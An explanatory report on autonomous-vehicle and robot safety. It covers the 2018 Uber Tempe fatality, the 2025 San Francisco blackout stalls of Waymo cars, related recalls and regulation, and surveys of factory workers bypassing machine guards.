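In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 participants, two at a time, carry coloured blocks across a small workspace and build towers while a robot crossed their paths. The robot used a different method of predicting human movement in each of five trials. Participants often did not return the robot's cooperation, and more efficient robot movement often made people less efficient and less comfortable. This weakens the case for joint prediction in tight spaces, because people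 won't always make room when a planner relies on them to, and they may resent it when they do.

Stopping can burden people as well. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of encounters with robots in places such as airports, describes a robot that halted in front of passengers, who couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. When they began to walk around it, it started moving again, and a mother and child had to hurry to get past. Trautman had noticed something similar, and kept his robot turning on the spot while it searched for a path so that people wouldn't think it was switched off.

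Even so, people may prefer a robot that stops. *Look Further* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behavior, and passing quickly as the least. It also describes planners that move the robot aside early to make room for pedestrians, so the robot takes on more of the effort.

### A bag will not step aside

Trautman's problem concerns known people, but a default-human rule adds supposed people to the scene by counting unidentified objects as human. This increases n in his cost formula while the floor stays the same size, so the cost of the best path can only rise. His first tracking system also added people, because it mistook shadows, parts of walls and even pizzas for pedestrians, and he replaced it before the experiments.

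His remedy doesn't carry over to objects that the robot only assumes are people. If the robot treats a bag left on the floor as a person, a joint planner will predict that the bag will make room. When the robot approaches and the bag doesn't move, the planner drops that prediction and searches for a way around. This works only if the remaining space is wide enough for the margin the robot gives a person.

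A bag half a metre wide in the middle of the three-metre corridor leaves 1.25 metres on each side. A robot half a metre wide that treats the bag as an ordinary obstacle can pass through either gap with more than 30 centimetres to spare on each side. If the robot has to stay nearly two metres from the bag, as the kitchen robot does when an object might be a person, it has no route.

Expecting someone to yield is also a kind of permission, because it lets the robot proceed as if the person will get out of the way. To be cautious, the robot must therefore treat an unidentified object as something that may move into its path but will never move out of it. This leaves the robot less room than it would have around a known person, who might step aside, or a known bag, which won't move into its path.

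The robot could ask. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) notes that Trautman and Krause's approach should work for agents in motion, and describes robots that use speech, gestures or a light touch to get people to clear the way. If the supposed bag answers or moves, the robot learns that it is a person. If nothing happens, the robot still can't tell, because a sleeping child might not respond either.

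## The 2018 Tempe crash, where an unidentified object did not stop the car

A robot in a corridor can stop beside a bag and ask whether it is a person, but a car travelling at 44 miles per hour has only a few seconds to decide how to treat something it can't identify. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

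In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and software that did all the driving on mapped routes. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

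### Second by second

The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", its label for anything unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
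| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Ends the delay, sounds an alert, plans to slow gradually |
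| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator turns the wheel |

The car was already slowing before the emergency, but only for an upcoming right turn. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian.

### How the software lost her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its label. For instance, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane.

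Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's past positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions, it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would.

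The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other". It assumed the object was static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The car followed this default-obstacle rule 1.5 seconds before impact, when it planned to steer around the pedestrian. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the car no longer had room to steer around her.

The software also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect these crossings. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-road.

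### One second without braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path, and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently unnecessarily. The car didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

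After the delay, the software braked up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard just to soften the impact.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, and it needed about 27 metres to stop from 43.2 miles per hour at 0.71 g. The limit on how quickly braking could build up would have made the stopping distance longer still. If the car had braked at once within both limits, it would have hit her at roughly 30 miles per hour instead of 39. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties. She would have had a better chance of surviving, but the car lost more braking time in the 4.4 seconds before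 the delay, when the software detected her and did not respond.

### The operator and the probable cause

Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before. While the car was moving on public roads during that trip, she was looking down 34 percent of the time. The NTSB notes that people are poor at monitoring automation and are more likely to become complacent when it seldom fails. The operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

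Two other safeguards were missing. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank commands from both systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's system was designed to protect pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 miles per hour, slightly below the car's speed.

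The Board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The probable-cause statement doesn't mention how the software handled unknown objects, but the Board separately found that Uber had not managed the risk that its software would fail to classify a pedestrian and predict her path.

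### Was there room to stop?

When the car first detected Herzberg, it was 350 feet (107 metres) away from her and travelling at 19.8 metres per second. As with the mapping robots, the stopping distance under steady braking is v²/2a. The last column shows how long the car could have kept its speed before it had to brake.

| Braking | Distance to stop | Time to spare after first detection |
|---|---|---|
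| 0.92 g, the car's capability on that road according to police | 22 m | 4.3 s |
| 0.71 g, the software's limit | 28 m | 4.0 s |
| 0.71 g, building up at 5 m/s³ | 41 m | 3.3 s |
| 0.3 g | 67 m | 2.0 s |

The NTSB allows only 3.5 seconds before the car must begin its hardest braking. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the 5.6 seconds before impact. This is too strict, because a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time without braking.

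Braking steadily at 0.19 g from first detection would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg. The software could therefore have slowed the car gently while it was still classifying her, instead of either ignoring her or braking violently.

### Would a default-human rule have saved her?

If the car had followed a default-human rule with the factory walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, then when it first detected Herzberg it would have had to slow for any unidentified object within 3.1 metres of its lane. Assuming half a second to react before braking at 0.71 g, the car would have needed the distance it would travel in about 1.9 seconds without braking to stop, and a person can walk 3.1 metres in that time.

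The rule would have applied to Herzberg in time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the neighbouring lane, which was 4.1 metres wide. Moving at 1.6 metres per second, she would have come within 3.1 metres of the car's lane about 3.3 seconds before impact, more than a second before the car's last chance to stop.

But a default that applied only while the software labelled her "other" would not have protected her, because it would have lapsed whenever the label changed. Between 2.6 and 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car had to start braking, the software labelled her a bicycle and predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. The car would have had to keep treating her as a possible pedestrian until it had good evidence that she wasn't one, as the Veo design can do in a factory.

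The same rule would make ordinary driving almost impossible. If an unidentified object stands y metres from the lane, the highest speed the rule allows is

v = 2a(y/w − t)

where a is the braking rate, w the walking speed and t the reaction time. An unrecognized bush two metres from the lane would limit the car to about 23 miles per hour. A sign one metre away would limit it to about 4. On a street lined with such things, the car would brake constantly.

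A map would help, because the software could have exempted any bush or sign on it, much as the Veo design subtracts fixed equipment. Uber's maps already included fixed objects such as buildings. The car would still have to brake for rubbish bins, bags and anything else that had appeared since the last survey.

A less drastic remedy is to keep a single track for each object, whatever its label, and to assume that an unknown object may move. In one second of tracking, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 1.6 metres, while a bush stays still. The lidar first detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact. If the software had spent the next second measuring her movement, the car would still have had about 80 metres to stop, which requires braking at only 0.26 g.

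This might have been enough without a blanket rule about unknown objects, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The software also predicted an object's path from the goal it assigned to that object, and it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle follows its lane. A longer record of her movement might not have outweighed that assumption. Tracking also wouldn't help with a person who stands still beside the road and then steps out. The car needs either to recognize the person or to leave room in case a stationary object moves.

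### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. Its software now kept an object's past positions when the label changed, and it could treat a pedestrian as intending to cross mid-road. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even if that would only soften an impact. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that chimed when the person driving looked away for several seconds.

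Uber then simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of the software. This version recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that it included changes besides better tracking, so the result doesn't show that better tracking alone would have saved her. Because the software recognized her, the simulation also didn't test how it would have treated her as an unknown object.

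Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. By then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. From that speed, a car braking at 0.71 g stops in about 9 metres, compared with 28 metres in Tempe, so the software has more time to check a hazard before it has to brake hard. The result is weak evidence of how often the car would have braked needlessly at 45 miles per hour.

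### False braking and the federal rule

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because needless hard braking can also cause a crash. Suppose another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 0.71 g and the driver behind brakes equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap of 30 metres to avoid a collision. If the front car slows at only 0.19 g, the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at about 0.2 g. A car that stops for no reason may also block the road, as robotaxis did in San Francisco in 2025.

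Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't attribute these to false braking, and some may have been the other driver's fault.

Ordinary cars with automatic braking can also brake when nothing is in the way. In February 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Complaints alone can't establish how often this happens per mile.

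NHTSA adopted a rule in 2024 that will require automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* also limits false braking. In two tests at 80 kilometres per hour, the system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. In one test, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart.

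These tests cover very few of the things a car might mistake for a hazard. They take place in daylight, with no other objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path, so a car could pass both and still brake hard for an unfamiliar bush. But the limit does allow gentle precautionary braking, including the 0.19 g that would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg.

The rule's pedestrian tests don't reproduce her crossing either. She came from the car's left at night, and the car was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour. The only test with a pedestrian crossing from the left takes place in daylight, at no more than 60 kilometres per hour.

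Manufacturers have to comply from September 2029, unless NHTSA finalizes its proposal of 24 November 2026 to move the date to September 2031. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency said that 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

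## The 2025 San Francisco blackout, where stopped robotaxis became the hazard

On 20 December 2025, taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, stopped in San Francisco because their software could not determine whether to go. Uber's test car in Tempe, by contrast, had kept driving while its software failed to work out what was ahead. Some of the Waymo taxis blocked intersections, buses and emergency crews, and had no driver on board to move them.

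A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers.

### A familiar object in an unfamiliar situation

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's post about the outage, explains that a car may also request a "confirmation check". According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, the car asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to cross, and it waits until someone answers. The staff advise the car but don't drive it. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), they suggest the safest action, and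 the car typically then proceeds by itself.

The cars stopped because they were unsure whether it was safe to cross, not because they had met an unrecognized entity. Waymo says they can confidently recognize a dark signal in most contexts. A default-human rule doesn't determine whether crossing is safe, and a better object detector would have helped little.

The confirmation step is still a form of default-deny, because a car in doubt may not cross until someone gives permission. Waymo introduced it early on "out of an abundance of caution" and says it worked well in smaller outages.

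### From afternoon to evening

The city gave its side in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing made with its fire, police and emergency departments. Combined with Waymo's filing, it gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline |
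| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which then gets stuck behind a stopped Waymo car |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move the car |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove another car, which is blocking a fire crew on its way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
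| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of problems with driverless cars peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA doesn't report what happened to the patient. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 156 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. But SFMTA concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the outage itself.

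The backlog of requests explains the evening stoppages better than the afternoon ones. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first few hours. Yet firefighters had to move one at about 2:20 pm, more than two hours before requests surged. That car may have stopped for some other reason, or local delays may have begun before the total number of requests surged.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once, because the cars still had to park or return to the depot. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it hadn't immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

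### Did 1,500 cars stop, or did cars stop 1,500 times?

According to the original data in Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and recorded 1,593 stoppages, almost two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote after the hearing that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" had stalled, but that figure counts stops, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco also reports that just over 800 cars entered the area and that some stopped more than once.

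The CPUC defines a stoppage as a stop that lasts at least two minutes and in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says its total may include cars stuck in congestion or waiting behind another vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. So the data don't show how many of the 1,593 were false stops.

According to Waymo, the car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 percent of cases. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it. SFCTA puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage, though some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved a car, while SFMTA found at least four.

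Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no stoppage. But one car stopped in the wrong place can hold up everyone behind it. The stoppage count also doesn't distinguish a two-minute wait from a 40-minute obstruction. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic.

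### How a fleet runs out of people to ask

An invented example shows how the backlog could have arisen. Suppose a company has 500 cars and 40 remote staff, each of whom can answer 60 requests an hour. If each car asks for help six times an hour during a blackout, the staff receive 3,000 requests an hour but can answer only 2,400, so the queue grows by 600 requests an hour.

The backlog won't grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. If each car asks once for every ten minutes it spends driving, the system settles at 400 cars driving and 100 standing still. Each request then takes two and a half minutes on average, long enough to count as a stoppage.

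A small change can make this much worse. If the streets become so chaotic that each answer takes two minutes instead of one, the staff can handle only 1,200 requests an hour. The system then settles with 200 cars driving and 300 standing still, and each request takes 15 minutes, six times as long as before.

Stopped cars can also generate new requests by blocking other robotaxis. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some of Waymo's cars were blocking each other, and suggested that a poor system for sorting requests can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. For instance, if staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear the second car in a line to go while the first is still waiting. The second car can't move, and it may have to send another request.

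On an ordinary day, the same company would have far more staff than it needs. Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours, because of a badly parked van or a burst pipe, for example. That makes 250 requests an hour. If the causes are unrelated, the number typically varies by only about 16, and it exceeds 300 in roughly one hour in a thousand. Five people could therefore handle nearly every hour, apart from brief peaks. Planning is even easier for a larger fleet, because fluctuations in unrelated requests partly cancel out.

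In a blackout, every car becomes uncertain about the same thing at the same time, so their requests for help don't average out. Demand rises to twelve times the average, and even the 40 staff in the example, eight times as many as the company normally needs, can't keep up. Answering every request promptly would take 50 people, about 45 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Planning for the average fails here because it assumes that the cars' requests are independent, just as ten readings of a dark chair leg can mislead a mapping robot that treats their errors as independent.

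Waymo has not disclosed enough to calculate the real backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but not how many were on duty that evening. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars it has per remote operator. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the episode an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

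To fix this, Waymo now answers the question once for the whole fleet. An alert warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and Waymo can then mark a region as blacked out. Cars that come to a dark light there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If five of every six requests in the example were about dark lights, this would reduce the total from 3,000 an hour to 500, which nine people could handle. But a shared answer can be wrong for many cars at once, for instance if police are directing traffic at some of the dark intersections.

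### When standing still is not a safe state

A self-driving car's equivalent of a factory arm's safe state is the "minimal risk condition", a stable stop for when it can't continue its trip. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach this condition without human help. Smith, a legal scholar, has pushed for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, should arguably count as level 3 instead.

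In the kitchen example, waiting was the only action that broke no rule. On a street, waiting can endanger people, so the car has to check a stopping place as carefully as a movement. A shield that can only block actions and stop the car can't do this. It also needs rules about where the car may stop, and the car needs a permitted way to get there.

A stopped robotaxi is most dangerous on a fast road. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Many stopped in the middle of the road. In Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a passenger described being stranded on an elevated ring road during a trip that took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars, though police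 reported no injuries. A driver travelling at 70 kilometres per hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.71 g needs about 56 metres to stop. If a lorry hides the stationary robotaxi until the driver is closer than that, braking alone won't prevent a crash.

The police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause and continued to investigate. Apollo Go had still not disclosed the specific cause in September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stall to a lost connection with Baidu's servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. The incident shows the harm that stopping in a live lane can cause, but because this explanation is a media account and not an official finding, it does not establish that a default-deny rule was responsible.

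A rule that a car must always clear the lane would also be dangerous. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by General Motors' Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet, or about six metres (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The car should have stayed where it was, no matter how much traffic it held up.

The right fallback depends on what the car can confirm about the space around and beneath it. At a dark traffic signal, a car with a clear view in all directions can creep across or pull over. After a collision with a pedestrian, the space under the car may be unknown, so default-deny is the right rule and the car should not move until someone has checked.

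Waymo's cars have also moved off too early. Ten days before the blackout, the company filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) with NHTSA. The report describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

### Blocking ambulances and driving into emergency scenes

After the blackout, SFMTA asked the CPUC to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to require robotaxi companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, hold joint exercises with public agencies, and report where and for how long their cars stop. Waymo had told the CPUC that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the CPUC's rulemaking needed to address. At the March hearing, Waymo apologized for the disruption and agreed that cities should not have to rely on first responders to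 remove its cars.

Waymo's government relations director also told the hearing that its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers do. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't settle the argument about the blackout, because a crash rate doesn't include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives late.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent a letter to driverless-car developers. The agency had documented cars that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, but also cars that "drove directly into active emergency scenes" or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency". It told developers to fix the problem immediately, said it would schedule meetings with them by the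 end of the month, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers if they did not address significant safety concerns. The letter does not include company names or the number of incidents.

A developer can't resolve both complaints just by changing how readily cars stop. Cars that stop less readily will block fewer ambulances but may drive into more emergency scenes, and vice versa. To reduce both errors, a car has to recognize an emergency scene early enough to stay out, and be able to move out of the way if it has already stopped in the wrong place.

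China may also restrict reliance on remote staff. 凤凰网 reports that the final draft of a mandatory national standard would require a self-driving system to choose a reasonable course of action by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that stood still until someone answered would presumably not comply.

### From more decisive driving to the freeway ban

After the blackout, Waymo promised that its cars would navigate dark signals "more decisively". In November 2026 it was in trouble because its cars had entered areas they should have stayed out of. There is no evidence that its post-blackout changes caused this. They concerned dark traffic lights, whereas the new incidents involved closed freeway lanes and police controlling traffic.

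The freeway problem had led to a recall earlier in the year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, either because they failed to recognize the zone or because they wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards. In the second case, avoiding one danger could lead the car into another. The robot beside the stove froze when two of its safety rules conflicted in a similar way, whereas these cars kept moving.

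Effective 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, despite restrictions and corrective measures that followed similar incidents in May. Another car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

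On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one about closed freeway lanes and the other about intersections where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the risk, but three more cars entered a coned-off stretch a few days later.

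To the extent that the cars failed to recognize the closures, they were applying a default-permit rule, because the software treated a lane as open unless it identified the lane as closed. The same company's cars had followed a default-deny rule at dark signals whenever they requested confirmation. A strict default-deny rule for lanes would require evidence that each lane is open, and a car that stopped on a freeway for lack of it would be standing in fast traffic. Leaving at the next exit or following other vehicles at a lower speed would be safer, provided the software detected the uncertainty early enough.

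The recall about directed traffic also matters for blackouts, because police had to direct traffic at some of San Francisco's dark intersections in December 2025. The recalled cars sometimes failed to stay stopped when an officer signalled them to wait. If Waymo lets its cars proceed without requesting confirmation at traffic lights that are out, the cars will have to detect officers on their own.

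## People who bypass safeguards that stop too often

Factory workers, drivers and owners of household robots can often get rid of a safeguard that annoys them, unlike people stuck behind a stopped Waymo taxi, who couldn't switch off the rule that kept it there. If the kitchen robot keeps stopping for heaps of laundry, its owner can react in four ways.

| Reaction | What the owner does | Result |
|---|---|---|
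| Tolerating the stops | Waits, or picks up the laundry each time | The robot works slowly and still protects people |
| Rearranging the home | Keeps laundry in a basket the robot recognizes | The robot stops less often and still protects people |
| Disabling the safeguard | Turns off the rule about unidentified objects | The robot works at full speed and may hit a child under a blanket |
| Abandoning the robot | Leaves it in a cupboard | The robot does no work and endangers nobody |

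Only disabling the safeguard leaves a working robot without protection. The best evidence on how often people do this, and why, comes from factories.

### Bypassed guards in German factories

In the early 2000s, inspectors for Germany's workplace accident insurers suspected that workers in metalworking companies were deliberately bypassing the guards on their machines. The accident statistics had no category for this, so the insurers commissioned two surveys, which Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) describe in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*.

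For the first survey, 940 people filled in a short questionnaire. About 65 percent were inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other company staff attending training courses. On average, they estimated that almost 37 percent of protective devices were bypassed, permanently or some of the time. The company safety specialists estimated just under a third. The respondents also attributed nearly a quarter of all workplace accidents to bypassing. These are informed guesses, because nobody counted the devices or traced the accidents.

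The second survey covered 202 machines on which inspectors had found a bypassed device or heard about one from staff. Twenty-seven accidents and 13 near accidents had happened on these machines. Bypassing may not have caused all of them, and the survey had no comparison group of machines with working guards.

Most of the reasons concerned getting the work done. In the first survey, 43 percent of the reasons were about time: working faster, pressure to perform or higher output. In the second, about a quarter of the operators said bypassing sped up the work or raised output, and about 8 percent said it helped them clear faults. In about 9 percent of cases, the work required bypassing. Among machines with guards bypassed for automatic running or setting up, 30 to 40 percent had no safe way to do the job with the guard working.

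Bypassing a device took 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of the cases needed no special tool or key. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to do it.

When workers bypassed a guard for one task, more than two-thirds of the time they didn't restore it for automatic running. In those cases, a worker who only wanted a better view while adjusting a tool also lost the guard's protection during production, as did everyone else who used the machine. About 5 percent of the operators didn't know that their machine had a bypassed guard.

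The operators also thought the danger was small. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated it 2.53 on average, while the inspectors rated it 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues explain the difference by saying that someone who has worked at a bypassed machine many times without injury comes to believe that nothing will happen.

Many of these guards follow a crude default-human rule. A door switch stops the machine whenever the door is open, because someone might be reaching in. If a worker opens the door only to look, the stop is false. But the surveys didn't measure how many stops were false, and respondents complained more about the device blocking their view (2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4) than interrupting their work (1.98). The study is therefore good evidence that people bypass safeguards that hinder them, but weaker evidence about false stops.

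### Newer figures

DGUV, the umbrella organization of the German accident insurers, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had bypassed safeguards, 10 percent permanently and 17.2 percent for certain tasks. This doesn't prove that bypassing has declined since 2006, because the earlier figure counted devices, not machines, and covered only metalworking. In the wood and metal industries, the new estimate was 39.6 percent of machines.

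The respondents most often said that people bypass safeguards when troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3 percent), followed by setting up (52.1 percent) and repair (51.1 percent). About a quarter knew of an accident that bypassing had caused in a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French news report on the survey, puts injuries from bypassing at roughly 10,000 a year in Germany.

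Managers seem to influence how often people bypass safeguards. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines had bypassed safeguards, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. The accident rate was also about twice as high. However, managers are more likely to notice bypassing where it is common, so their tolerance may not explain the whole gap.

The type of safeguard also matters. Among respondents, 45.4 percent said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors with switches. Only 14.9 percent said this of protective devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when something interrupts a beam. DGUV explains that workers find these devices less of a hindrance. This is mildly encouraging for sensor systems such as FreeMove, though a light barrier monitors a fixed boundary and doesn't have to distinguish a person from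 a toolbox.

When asked what would prevent bypassing, 72.4 percent of respondents chose "intelligent safeguards", a category that includes cameras able to tell people from machinery and controls that detect when someone has bypassed a safeguard. The cameras would give people less reason to bypass safeguards, and the controls would make bypassing harder to hide.

### How ISO 14119 assesses the incentive

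ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks, the devices that stop a machine or prevent it from starting while a guard is open. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause on designing machines "to minimize the motivation to defeat" interlocks. An informative annex offers guidance on assessing that motivation but sets no requirements.

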